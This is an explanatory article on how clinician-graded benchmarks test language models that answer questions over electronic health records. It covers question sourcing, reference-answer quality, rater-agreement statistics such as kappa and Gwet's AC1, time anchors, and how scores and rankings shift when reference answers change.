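# Clinician-graded benchmarks for language models answering questions over electronic health records

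## What these benchmarks test and how agreement is measured

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file, which contains notes by doctors and nurses and structured data such as laboratory values and medication lists. A growing number of hospitals let clinicians ask a large language model plain-language questions about these records, using tools such as Stanford's ChatEHR. Clinician-graded benchmarks test how well a model answers such questions. Each benchmark consists of real records, questions about them, and reference answers that clinicians wrote or checked and that the benchmark treats as correct. A person or a program compares the model's answers with the reference answers.

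*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes an item of this kind. A patient comes to the hospital with upper abdominal discomfort, and the model has to give the patient's history of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). It may use only notes that predate the admission note, a cut-off called the time anchor. The record holds two alcohol-related episodes, in December 2020 and May 2022, and two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, a pancreatic enzyme that usually rises in the blood during an attack, was normal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the most recent notes, named the two episodes but left out the two later admissions.

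Everything in that answer is true, but it could still mislead because it omits the two recent admissions with normal lipase. Those admissions are a reason to look for another cause of the pain, and a doctor who reads only about the confirmed attacks may conclude that this is another one. Cahoon and colleagues measure omissions and unsupported statements separately. Fact recall is the share of the facts in the reference answer that the model's answer contains. Fact precision is the share of the facts in the model's answer that the reference supports. If the reference contained only those four events, the answer would score 2/4 = 0.5 on recall and 2/2 = 1 on precision.

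### Why a record is hard to read

*Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2024) reviews 47 papers on the subject and divides the record into structured data and free-text notes. Structured data follow standard terminologies and usually sit in database tables, so a program can answer a question by turning it into a database query. Free-text notes have almost no fixed form. For example, a lipase value has its own row in a laboratory table, but a doctor's opinion that alcohol brought on an attack of pancreatitis usually appears only in a note.

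The 68 patients in the benchmark that includes the pancreatitis item had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. The researchers included only patients with at least 100 notes, so these are people with long histories. Many notes repeat one another because clinicians copy earlier text into new entries. A line from 2020 can appear in dozens of later notes and look current in all of them. A note's date can also mislead, because a note written in August may describe older events alongside that day's findings.

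Searching for a word is also unreliable. "No evidence of pancreatitis" and "mother had pancreatitis" both contain the word, but neither means that the patient ever had the disease. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang point out that abbreviations can be ambiguous, since "pt" can stand for "patient" or "physical therapy." They also warn that records contain gaps and contradictions, so the correct answer is sometimes that the question cannot be answered from the record.

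*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared 14 language models with a simple string-matching program on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The program answered 45.4% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the questions require beyond finding the right word.

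### MIMIC and the privacy problem

Most countries restrict the sharing of patient records by law, so when a research team tests a model on its own hospital's files, other teams may be unable to repeat the test. Researchers therefore tend to rely on the few collections that can legally be shared. The main one is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Its creators removed names and other identifying details, and researchers get access by signing a data agreement.

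Many of the question-answering studies that Bardhan, Roberts and Wang reviewed use MIMIC-III, whose successor, MIMIC-IV, appeared in 2020. The other popular source is a set of clinical notes released by a series of research competitions now called n2c2. Labeling is slow because someone with clinical training has to read the file to determine the right answer, so researchers tend to reuse collections that already have labels. As a result, benchmarks with different names can draw on the same Boston patients, many of them in intensive care.

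### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, a 2026 paper, reports that language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams but that these scores are a poor reflection of clinical practice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a clearly written paragraph and usually lists the possible answers, so the difficulty is in the medicine. When the question is about a patient's record, the medicine may be easy but the relevant facts hard to find. For example, listing a patient's four hospital admissions takes no medical degree, but it does require finding all four in the record. Most evaluations have nonetheless used exams. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, cites a review in the medical journal *JAMA* in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

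The most quoted figure for the gap comes from BRIDGE, a benchmark published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, the best model scored 92 on medical exams and only 44.8% on BRIDGE. But *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these scores to two different models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on the exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE. The mix-up makes little difference because the two BRIDGE scores are within each other's margin of error.

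The bigger problem is that the press release gives BRIDGE's overall score as a percentage, although it is not the share of questions answered correctly. BRIDGE has 87 tasks from 59 data sources in nine languages, and its overall score is an average across tasks that use different measures. The best model scored 87.6 on judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another, but the best scores were 18.4 on question answering and 9.9 on translating clinical text into standard codes. Subtracting the average from an exam mark therefore doesn't give a meaningful result.

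Some of the shortfall also has little to do with understanding. The 44.8 comes from runs in which the model saw only instructions. Given five worked examples, Gemini-1.5-Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the paper. On one task, marking named items in medical text, it rose from 37.5 to 96.4, so it could evidently do the task once it had seen what form of answer the scoring expected.

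Newer scores have changed little. The project's public leaderboard, *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models by April 8, 2026. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B led without examples, at 46.7, while Gemini-1.5-Pro still led with five examples, at 55.5. But the leaderboard names no proprietary models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so its top scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

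BRIDGE is also only loosely related to the benchmarks covered here. Few of its tasks involve a question about one patient's whole file, and 19 of the 87 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Wu and colleagues took their reference labels from the original datasets and did not have clinicians review them again. They acknowledge that privacy limits left some tasks with overlapping sources (six have MIMIC in their names). BRIDGE does support the narrower claim that a high exam score does not guarantee a high score on clinical text. A high score on one test using clinical text does not guarantee a high score on another, either. Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3% on the Finnish questions but 39.1 on BRIDGE without examples, so the kind of question matters at least as much as the fact that the text is real.

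### Where clinicians come in, and how to measure whether they agree

Clinicians write the reference answers, or check drafts of them, before anyone scores a model. They may also grade the model's answers by comparing them with the reference answers. In many benchmarks, software does most of the grading, and clinicians check a sample of its grades.

Errors in the reference and errors in grading affect a model's score differently. If the clinicians who set the pancreatitis reference had overlooked the August admission, a model that found it would gain no recall and would lose precision, because the reference would not support the extra fact. If the reference is complete but a grader misses the sentence about August in the model's answer, the model loses recall it had earned. Two doctors can also agree readily on whether an answer matches a reference while disagreeing about what the reference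 should contain, so high agreement at one stage does not imply high agreement at the other.

The plainest such figure is the percentage of items on which two people independently give the same judgment. It flatters them when one judgment is much more common than the other. If nearly every reference answer is right, two clinicians who tick "correct" without reading will agree nearly every time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

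kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians each judge whether 100 reference answers are correct. Each approves 90, and they give the same verdict on 90. With those approval rates, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is about 0.44.

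| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First clinician: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two clinicians each say yes to 90 of 100 items and their verdicts match on 90, their observed agreement is 0.90. If their verdicts were independent, both would be expected to say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each clinician had instead said yes to 50 items and no to 50, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.80.

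Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that, with two raters and two possible verdicts, the paradox tends to appear once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of the total. When raters judge reference answers that have already been through some quality control, one verdict will nearly always exceed that share.

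With three or more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each verdict. Fleiss' kappa is also subject to the paradox, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* attributes to all measures of the kappa type. When nearly all labels are the same, some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same basic formula but estimates chance agreement in a way that stays low when one verdict dominates. In the example above, its chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88.

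The same 100 pairs of verdicts yield 0.44 or 0.88, depending on the formula. The gap is smaller in real ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder; the lowest kappa was 0.565, and the lowest AC1 was 0.757. That paper describes the first value as "moderate" and the second as "substantial," using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch drew up for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying this scale to AC1, because the two coefficients are not comparable.

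The low kappa still reflects a real disagreement about which answers are bad, which the AC1 of 0.88 obscures. At least one of the two clinicians in the example rejected 15 of the answers, but both rejected only 5 of them, so the pair agreed on just a third of the suspect answers. This matters because the purpose of such a check is to find bad reference answers.

In an audit of *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark in obstetrics and gynecology, three resident physicians each reviewed the same 100 reference answers and judged 95, 93 and 98 of them correct. When labels are this lopsided, kappa can be low even if reviewers usually agree. Counting "incorrect" and "uncertain" together, the first two physicians would agree on about 89 answers by chance alone, so if they had agreed on 94, kappa would have been only 0.47. With so few answers judged incorrect or uncertain, one changed verdict can also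 shift kappa noticeably.

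## Choosing the patient records and the questions

Researchers must choose whose records to use and what to ask about them before clinicians can write or check reference answers. The most realistic questions come from people caring for the patient, but hospitals restrict who may open a record, and reading one can take half an hour or more. Benchmark makers therefore use substitutes for these questions, and each substitute changes what the benchmark tests.

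### Templates filled by a program

*emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first large public set of questions about patient records. Physicians at the US Veterans Administration supplied 976 of the original questions. Another 5,696 came from *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), for which eleven medical students read 71 patient records. A program replaced the medical terms with placeholders, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of (medication)?" After experts corrected the output, 680 templates remained.

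Pampari and colleagues filled the templates using notes from the n2c2 competitions, in which experts had already labeled items such as drug names and doses. Where a label linked nitroglycerin to 40 mg, the program wrote a question about the dosage of nitroglycerin and took the line containing the dose as the answer. This produced 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes without requiring clinicians to read the notes to answer the questions.

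The program can generate questions at that scale, but only about information that somebody has already labeled. Only 53% of the question types have answers in emrQA. The physicians' question "How much does the patient smoke?" has none because the labels did not include amounts smoked.

The method also makes the questions easy. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, sampled 50 question-answer pairs from each of emrQA's two largest parts, one about medications and one about how problems, tests and treatments relate. The answer repeated the question's key phrase in 96% of the medication pairs and 100% of the relation pairs, because the program takes the drug's name from the same line it returns as the answer. The program would not ask about metronidazole when the note uses the brand name Flagyl, as a doctor might well do.

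Many of emrQA's questions are also near copies of one another. Yue and colleagues trained a reading model on 20% of the medication questions, or 5% of the relation questions, and it did about as well as when trained on all of them. They then had medical experts write 50 new questions about MIMIC notes. The model had scored 95 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer on emrQA's relation questions. On the new questions, it scored 72 on the 12 that used emrQA's templates with new medical terms, 57 on the 21 that rephrased emrQA's questions, and 35 on the 17 that asked something different. These groups are small, but the scores fall in the order expected of a model that has learned the templates.

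Researchers still use question templates, partly because the same template can be used for many patients. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) has 48 templates, written in consultation with blood specialists. For *ObGynLongBench*, a language model extracted decision rules from textbooks and guidelines. Each rule has a question template and the circumstances in which it applies. Programs and AI agents then looked for pregnancies that matched those circumstances.

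### Questions written while reading a note

For *Learning to Ask Like a Physician*, Lehman, Lialin and colleagues (2022) wanted questions that nobody had planned in advance. They gave ten medical experts, from senior medical students to practicing doctors, MIMIC discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital. Each expert read as if taking over the patient's care, wrote down any question that came up, and marked the shortest piece of text that had prompted it. The dataset, DiSCQ, has 2,029 questions from 114 summaries.

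*EHRNoteQA* (2024) reproduces one of these questions. A woman admitted with chest pain develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on her second day in the hospital. The expert marked "atrial fibrillation" and asked, "Were interventions done?" The question can't be answered without the marked text, and in a sample of 100 questions, only 46 made sense on their own. The answer is in the next sentence of the summary, which reports that her doctors doubled her dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. Experts who read line by line sometimes ask about things that come up next in the note.

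The questions are much more varied than emrQA's. Only 22 of 100 sampled questions fit an emrQA template, and 17 of those were little more than the name of a problem or test followed by a question mark. Lehman and colleagues also examined an earlier set of expert-written questions that had to be answerable from the note. More than half of a sample from that set followed emrQA's templates, which suggests that this requirement pushes experts toward predictable questions.

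Dropping the requirement leaves many questions with no answer in the record. DiSCQ does not include answers. When Lehman and colleagues checked 50 of the experts' questions that their retrieval model had failed to answer, they found an answer in the record for only 36%. That sample leaves out questions the model could answer, so the share for DiSCQ as a whole should be higher. Anyone turning such questions into a benchmark must either discard many of them, which brings back the bias toward answerable questions, or accept "the record does not contain the answer" as a reference answer.

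The choice of experts matters too. About half of the summaries had two readers, whose agreement on which words prompted a question was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). Lehman and colleagues calculated agreement word by word, which makes the readers look further apart than they were. In one case, one reader marked a high blood pressure reading and the other marked "hypertension," but both asked about the patient's normal blood pressure. Even so, ten other experts would probably have produced a noticeably different set of questions.

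### Requests written without a record

For *MEDALIGN*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) avoided the access problem by collecting the questions first and finding the patients afterward. They emailed Stanford clinicians a link to an online form. Each clinician imagined a typical case and wrote requests for a hypothetical AI assistant, such as "Has she ever been on a statin before?" The researchers also asked when the clinician would use each request and whether it applied to patients in general.

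Fifteen clinicians submitted 1,314 requests, and 983 remained after Fleming and colleagues removed near-duplicates. About 68% of these are requests to find and summarize information, and only 17% resemble the diagnosis and treatment questions in licensing exams. The group is small, however, and a few clinicians wrote a large share of the requests, including one who wrote 278 of the original requests. Internal medicine, radiology and neurology account for 92%, and primary care for only three requests.

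Fleming and colleagues next looked for a suitable patient for each of the 407 requests marked as applying to patients in general. They combined each request with the clinician's remarks about its use and searched the records of 77,200 patients using BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Team members then judged whether the top five records suited the request. For 303 requests (74%), at least one did, whereas only 38% of records drawn at random were suitable.

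Those two percentages are not comparable, because the search had five attempts to find a suitable record and random selection had one. If every random record had an independent 38% chance of being suitable, five of them would include a suitable one 1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91% of the time. The true figure would be lower, since some requests suit almost every patient and others almost none. The search's first result was suitable for 59% of requests, and comparing that with 38% is fair, so the search helped, but by less than the difference between the original two percentages.

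The matching also changed the mix of requests. The 576 that applied only to particular kinds of patients dropped out, as did 104 general ones for which the search found no suitable record. Clinicians wrote reference answers for the remaining 303. Requests about planning care make up 14% of the 983 but 7% of the 303, and requests for help with a diagnosis fall from 3.4% to 1.3%. A MedAlign score therefore gives more weight to looking things up than the clinicians' own requests did. The matched record also doesn't belong to the patient the clinician had in mind, so the statin question may be paired with a patient for whom no doctor would ask it.

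### Patients' own questions

Patients also ask about their records, and many message their doctors through hospital websites, but no public dataset links those messages to the records. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) introduces ArchEHR-QA, which approximates such a dataset by pairing posts from a public health forum with the records of similar patients in MIMIC.

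The researchers searched the forum for words such as "ICU" and "emergency room" and read the posts that came up. Because patients and doctors use different vocabulary, the researchers added standard diagnosis names to both the posts and the hospital notes before running a BM25 search. For each post, they read the ten best-matching discharge summaries and kept a match only if it could plausibly answer the question. They then edited the post to fit the record, for example by changing "mother" to "father" or an age of 56 to 58. Finally, they worked with a clinician to restate each post as a short question, which cut the average length from 91 words to about 10.

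The first version of ArchEHR-QA has 134 cases. The 2026 edition has 167, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). The posts preserve real patients' worry, spelling and missing context, which questions written by a doctor or generated from a template would not.

Pairing a posted question with another patient's record weakens the link between the two. In one case, the poster's husband has tuberculous meningitis and felt sick when he took the drug rifampicin on an empty stomach. The poster describes a new schedule built around breakfast and lunch and asks whether it is right. The clinician's version is "Is there a specified order to take the prescribed medications?" The patient in the matched record went home on gradually decreasing doses of a steroid, so the reference answer explains the steroid schedule. The post never mentions a steroid, and a reply about rifampicin and meals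 would not match the reference. Soni and Demner-Fushman write that no pairing changed what the poster wanted to know, which is hard to reconcile with this case.

### The time anchor

A record keeps growing, so the right answer to a question depends on when someone asks it. The table shows how one fixed answer about the pancreatitis patient scores at four time anchors. The answer names the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022, and the reference in this example covers only the four events described earlier.

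| Time anchor | Events the reference should list | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | December 2020 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| End of May 2022 | December 2020, May 2022 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| July 2022 | December 2020, May 2022, June 2022 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| September 2022 | December 2020, May 2022, June 2022, August 2022 | 2/4 | 2/2 |

The answer is perfect at the end of May but misses half of the facts by September. In January 2021, half of it would describe events that had not happened yet. The medical meaning of the history also changes. In May the history points to alcohol as the cause, but by September it gives a reason to look for another one.

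emrQA has no time anchor. For "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?", Pampari and colleagues counted every relevant line across the patient's notes as part of the answer, because the condition can change during treatment. Fleming and colleagues set the anchor at the last timestamp in each record. That is simple, since they had nothing to remove, but a record may stop at a moment when no clinician would ask anything. Four of MedAlign's 276 records include the patient's death.

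Cahoon and colleagues chose the time of the admission note because doctors review a patient's history at that point. They showed the note to a language model that drafted the questions, but they did not allow it as evidence. The note already summarizes the history, so a model answering the questions could have copied the answer from it.

A model that can search a database needs a stricter barrier than an instruction to ignore later entries. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a program builds a separate copy of the patient's data before each question, containing only the rows available before the cutoff, and all of the model's search tools work on that copy. For test results, the filter should use the date the result was reported. If a nurse draws blood on Monday and the laboratory reports the result on Wednesday, a filter based on the sample date would reveal Wednesday's result to a model answering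 as of Tuesday.

Filtering by date does not solve every problem with free text. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes can mention decisions before anyone carries them out. These mentions are a serious problem when a model has to predict an event such as discharge, because a note that says "home tomorrow" reveals the answer. They matter less for questions about the record, since a doctor at that moment could have read the same line, but the reference answer has to distinguish what the doctors planned from what they had done.

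### Which patients to include

A random sample of all a hospital's patients would give an average score that applies to the hospital's usual mix, including patients with short records. Cahoon and colleagues sampled at random, but only from adults with at least 100 notes. The MedAlign patients, also from Stanford, had a median of 101 notes, and one had only 12. A similar cutoff would have excluded nearly half of these patients.

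Long records seem to be harder for models. In *ObGynLongBench*, accuracy fell steadily across four groups of cases as the records got longer. Length may not be the only cause, because a woman with a longer file may also have a more complicated pregnancy. A comparison on the same cases is more convincing evidence that length matters, with Google's Gemini-3-Flash answering 79.1% correctly from only the relevant evidence and 68.7% from the full history up to the decision. Simply shortening the record doesn't solve the problem, though. Most of the 17 models did worse with only that day's entries than with the full history, because some of the evidence was in older entries.

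How much a long record lowers scores also depends on the system. Cahoon and colleagues measured length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each a little shorter than an average English word. In 63 of their 508 questions, the oldest supporting fact lay more than 180,000 tokens back. Models that received only the most recent notes had fact recall 0.16 lower on these questions, or 0.25 lower when the researchers capped the input at 180,000 tokens. Systems that searched the whole record showed no significant drop. A benchmark of long records therefore lowers scores in general and can also change which system scores highest.

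Stratified sampling divides patients into groups and draws from each, so grouping by record length guarantees that both short and long records appear. The myeloma researchers chose 100 patients this way, grouping them by the number of reports and the date of the latest data. A model's average score then depends on how many patients are drawn from each group. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on short records and 70% on long ones, and 80% of a hospital's patients have short records. The same model would score about 86% on a random sample, 80% on a sample with equal groups, and 70% on a sample of long records.

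Most benchmarks have used whatever records were available. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) compares seven datasets, including its own. Five draw on MIMIC, and only MedAlign uses the full record. Four rely on discharge summaries, in which a doctor has already condensed the hospital stay, leaving much less to search. ArchEHR-QA gives the model even less text, an excerpt averaging 381 words, because its creators cut paragraphs irrelevant to the question. Its patients are very ill (104 of the 134 cases come from intensive care), but finding the relevant passage is far easier than in a file of 400 notes. Exclusions can also remove difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues, for instance, left out newborns and patients who had died.

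Researchers must also decide how many questions to ask about each patient. Cahoon and colleagues have 508 questions about 68 people, or more than seven each, while *ObGynLongBench* has 1,500 about 976 pregnancies. Extra questions about the same patient take less work to add, but they provide less information if a model that misreads a record once tends to misread it again. In *ObGynLongBench*, 240 patients had two consecutive decision points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got the second one right 61.4% of the time after a correct first answer and 48.8% after a wrong one. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were almost the same, at 67.3% and 66.7%.

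## Reference answers written by clinicians

Clinicians wrote the reference answers for MedAlign and ArchEHR-QA in their own words. Fleming and colleagues illustrate the work with an invented record and a request to summarize a woman's strokes and the neurological problems they caused. An emergency note from October 2018 describes sudden weakness in her right arm and leg, and a scan report from later that evening places the stroke in the left basal ganglia, deep in the brain. A clinic note from May 2022 reports lost vision on her left side and new damage in three places.

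The reference answer gives the year and location of each stroke and links the weakness to the first and the vision loss to the second. To write it, a clinician has to combine several notes and decide what to leave out. This answer omits blood pressures and drugs, as most readers would expect. It also omits slight leg weakness found at the 2022 examination, which another clinician might have included because the request was about neurological problems.

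### MedAlign: one writer and a whole record

Fleming and colleagues assigned each of the 303 requests to a clinician in the submitter's specialty where possible, and otherwise to one chosen at random. No clinicians answered their own requests, so they had to work out what the submitter wanted from the wording alone, as a model does, and could misunderstand it. The paper does not describe any step in which submitters checked the answers.

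Before writing a reference answer, the clinician judged whether the request made sense for the patient (a question about an infant's smoking history would not) and whether the record contained everything needed to answer it. Fleming and colleagues don't report how many requests failed these checks. All 303 requests have a reference answer, so either every request passed both checks or some that failed stayed in the benchmark.

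Some requests call for information from outside the record. One is for the dose of a contrast agent and a pointer to the hospital's internal wiki, and another is for the normal sizes of a child's liver, spleen and kidneys. Writers could consult outside references, but the models received only the request and the record, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training for anything else.

The instructions called for a brief, clinically relevant answer but set no word limit. The median answer is 43 tokens (roughly 30 words), a quarter are at least 90 tokens, and the longest is 1,148. Fleming and colleagues capped the models' answers at 256 tokens, so no model could write an answer as long as the longest reference.

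Just reading the records for 303 answers would take over 150 hours at half an hour per record, the low end of an estimate that Fleming and colleagues cite. Even half an hour is too short to read most of these records in full. The median record has about 64,000 tokens, and if only half of them were prose, reading it at 250 words a minute would take about an hour and a half. A clinician who spends 30 minutes has to search and skim, and can miss a relevant line just as a model can.

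A second writer would roughly double this cost, and MedAlign mostly does without one. It has 303 answers to 303 requests, and Fleming and colleagues report neither agreement between writers nor a review of the finished answers. Their appendix does show one request with three writers, the question "Has she ever been on a statin before?" (Three clinicians also reviewed the models' answers to 50 requests, but the paper doesn't say whether they wrote their own answers to all of them.)

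All three clinicians indicated that the patient had taken statins. The first listed four statins and the problems she had with them, mostly nausea and vomiting. The second named only two, pravastatin and simvastatin, and wrote that she stopped them because of muscle pain and because they didn't work. The third named the same two and gave no reasons.

If only drug names count as facts, the third answer has a recall of 2/4 with the first as the reference, and the first has a precision of 2/4 with the third as the reference. An expert's correct answer can therefore lose half its marks because another expert wrote the reference. The instruction "brief and clinically relevant" does not specify whether the answer to a yes-or-no question about statins should also list side effects.

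### ArchEHR-QA: labels first, then 75 words

Soni and Demner-Fushman worked with a licensed clinician to label each sentence of the discharge summary as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians hired through the firm Centaur Labs then revised the labels and wrote the answers, and Demner-Fushman, a physician, revised both.

Under the guidelines, an answer should have about 75 words, or five sentences, and cite every essential sentence by number. Writers may not add or infer anything that the summary does not state. They write for a clinical reader even though a patient asked the question. *ArchEHR-QA 2025*, the organizers' BioNLP paper on the 2025 competition that used this dataset, explains the word limit by citing research in which users preferred paragraph-length answers.

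The word limit seems to have determined the length of the answers almost regardless of the case. They average 72.6 words, with a standard deviation of 3.4, although the excerpts range from 76 to 1,028 words. An average excerpt has 6.6 essential sentences, which the writer must compress into about five sentences. When one line of the note answers the question, the writer has room for other details.

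In the published example, a 59-year-old man had emergency surgery for an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, and his child asks why the doctors operated. The first two of the excerpt's nine sentences are essential. They report that he arrived for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm and that surgeons put in a tube graft. The third, which mentions two cardiac arrests, is supplementary. The other six, on matters such as intensive care and wound healing, are not relevant. The table paraphrases the clinician's answer.

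| Clinician's answer | Note sentence cited | Support in the note |
|---|---|---|
| He needed emergency repair because the aorta had ruptured | 1 | Full |
| A rupture needs immediate repair or the patient will die | None | None |
| The repair required a tube graft | 2 | Full |
| An aneurysm is very serious, and surgery cannot wait | None | None |
| The surgery was necessary because his heart stopped twice during it | 3 | Only for the two arrests |

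The two sentences without citations take up 35 of the 75 words. The one about ruptures is medically correct. The other is too broad, since doctors often monitor small, intact aneurysms for years before operating. The last sentence gives a cardiac arrest during an operation as the reason for starting it, which is backward. All three break the rule against adding or inferring information, and they passed Demner-Fushman's review. According to the example's caption, however, some sentences may be unsupported.

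A model that uses only information from the note loses marks against such a reference. In one of Soni and Demner-Fushman's tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave the rupture as the reason for the surgery and said the operation involved a 34-mm Dacron tube graft and deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which the surgical team cools the body and stops the blood flow. The note supports everything in the answer, which cited both essential sentences and no others.

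The clinician's answer can be split into six facts: the rupture, the risk of death, the graft, the urgency of aneurysm surgery in general, the two arrests, and the claim that the arrests prove the surgery was necessary. Llama 3.3 would have a fact recall of 2/6. Even an answer that included every relevant fact in the note would reach only 3/6, because the note doesn't support the other three. Llama 3.3 would also lose precision for mentioning the graft's size and material and the circulatory arrest, which are in the note but not in the clinician's answer.

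An answer can score higher by going beyond the note. When Llama 3.3 wrote its answer first and added citations afterward, it wrote that the surgery was necessary to prevent further bleeding and possible death, much like the clinician's second sentence. Llama 4 wrote that the surgeons operated to save the man's life after he had two cardiac arrests during the operation. The clinician's answer also gives events during the operation as a reason for it, so this error would raise Llama 4's score against that reference.

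*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes a case with the opposite problem, in which the clinician's answer is well supported by the note but leaves the patient's question largely unanswered. A patient with sludge in the bile duct asks whether medication could have cleared it without ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct through an endoscope. The note never compares the two treatments. The clinician's answer follows the note closely, describing the blockage, a stent and a second procedure without mentioning medication. A model that explained why medication would not have been enough would be more helpful, but the reference would not support its explanation.

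The guidelines require an answer to address the whole question using only information from the note, which is sometimes impossible. In the aneurysm case, the clinician added outside knowledge, and in the bile duct case, the clinician left part of the question unanswered. A model cannot infer which choice the writer of a given reference made.

### Agreement with labels a reviewer can see

Soni and Demner-Fushman report that the hired clinicians kept 77.1% of the original sentence labels and that Demner-Fushman then kept 84.7% of the clinicians' labels. Their counts give slightly lower figures of 76.9% (2,653 of 3,450) and 83.3% (2,874 of 3,450).

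These percentages are weaker evidence than the same agreement between people who label separately, because a reviewer who sees a label will usually leave it alone unless it looks wrong. Many sentences could reasonably be labeled either essential or supplementary. Two people working separately would often disagree on these, but a reviewer who accepts the existing label counts as agreeing.

Suppose two clinicians working separately would agree on 60% of labels. If one reviews the other's labels, judges half of them afresh and accepts the rest, they will agree on 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. Kappa would not correct for this, because its estimate of chance agreement assumes that the two people judged independently. The figure from the second review also partly measures Demner-Fushman's agreement with decisions she had helped make, because she helped set the first labels and the clinicians left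 most of them unchanged.

The edits are more informative than the percentages because most of them lowered a sentence's relevance rating. The clinicians moved 318 sentences from essential to supplementary and 212 from essential to not relevant. Demner-Fushman moved another 323 from essential to supplementary. About 885 sentences remained essential. Even if every other edit had made a sentence essential, the first version must have had at least 1,200 essential sentences. Each reviewer applied a stricter standard for essential sentences than the one before, and a third might have applied an even stricter one.

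Soni and Demner-Fushman report that 81.3% of the clinicians' wording in the answers remained after Demner-Fushman edited them. They compared the words in their dictionary forms and ignored very common ones. This measures how much of the text changed but not whether its meaning did. Lists of common words often include "not," so an edit that reversed a statement might not lower the figure. No second clinician wrote an answer from scratch, so the figure also doesn't measure how much two clinicians' answers would differ.

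### The 2025 competition: same answers, new references

Soni and colleagues used 120 of the cases for a shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same test data. Teams received 20 cases for development and 100 for testing. Their systems had to answer in at most 75 words and cite sentences from the note. Twenty-nine teams took part, and 24 described their systems and appear in the published results.

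The overall score is the average of two parts. The first is the F1 score for citations, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of cited sentences labeled essential and recall R is the share of essential sentences cited. The second is the average of six measures of how closely the answer's text resembles a reference text.

Soni and colleagues scored the submissions twice. They first used provisional sentence labels and a makeshift reference text made up of the essential note sentences and the questions, then used the revised labels and the clinicians' answers. The ranking changed sharply, although the systems' answers were the same.

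| System | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 53.7 (1st) | 34.1 (19th) |
| Neural | 51.5 (2nd) | 42.2 (8th) |
| LAMAR | 49.1 (4th) | 46.9 (1st) |
| FK | 41.2 (13th) | 46.6 (2nd) |

DMIS Lab's 19.6-point fall came mostly from the change of reference text. Its text score dropped from 48.8 to 15.4, accounting for 16.7 points of the fall, and its citation score dropped from 58.6 to 52.8, accounting for the other 2.9. On AlignScore, which measures whether one text's claims are consistent with another's, DMIS Lab scored 92.4 against the makeshift reference of note sentences and questions but 9.2 against the clinicians' answers. Its answers apparently stayed very close to the makeshift reference and did not resemble what a clinician would write.

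The revised labels marked fewer sentences as essential, which changed the citation scores. Neural's precision fell from 55.4 to 42.8 because fewer of the sentences it cited counted as essential, and its recall rose from 63.8 to 81.0 because there were fewer essential sentences to find.

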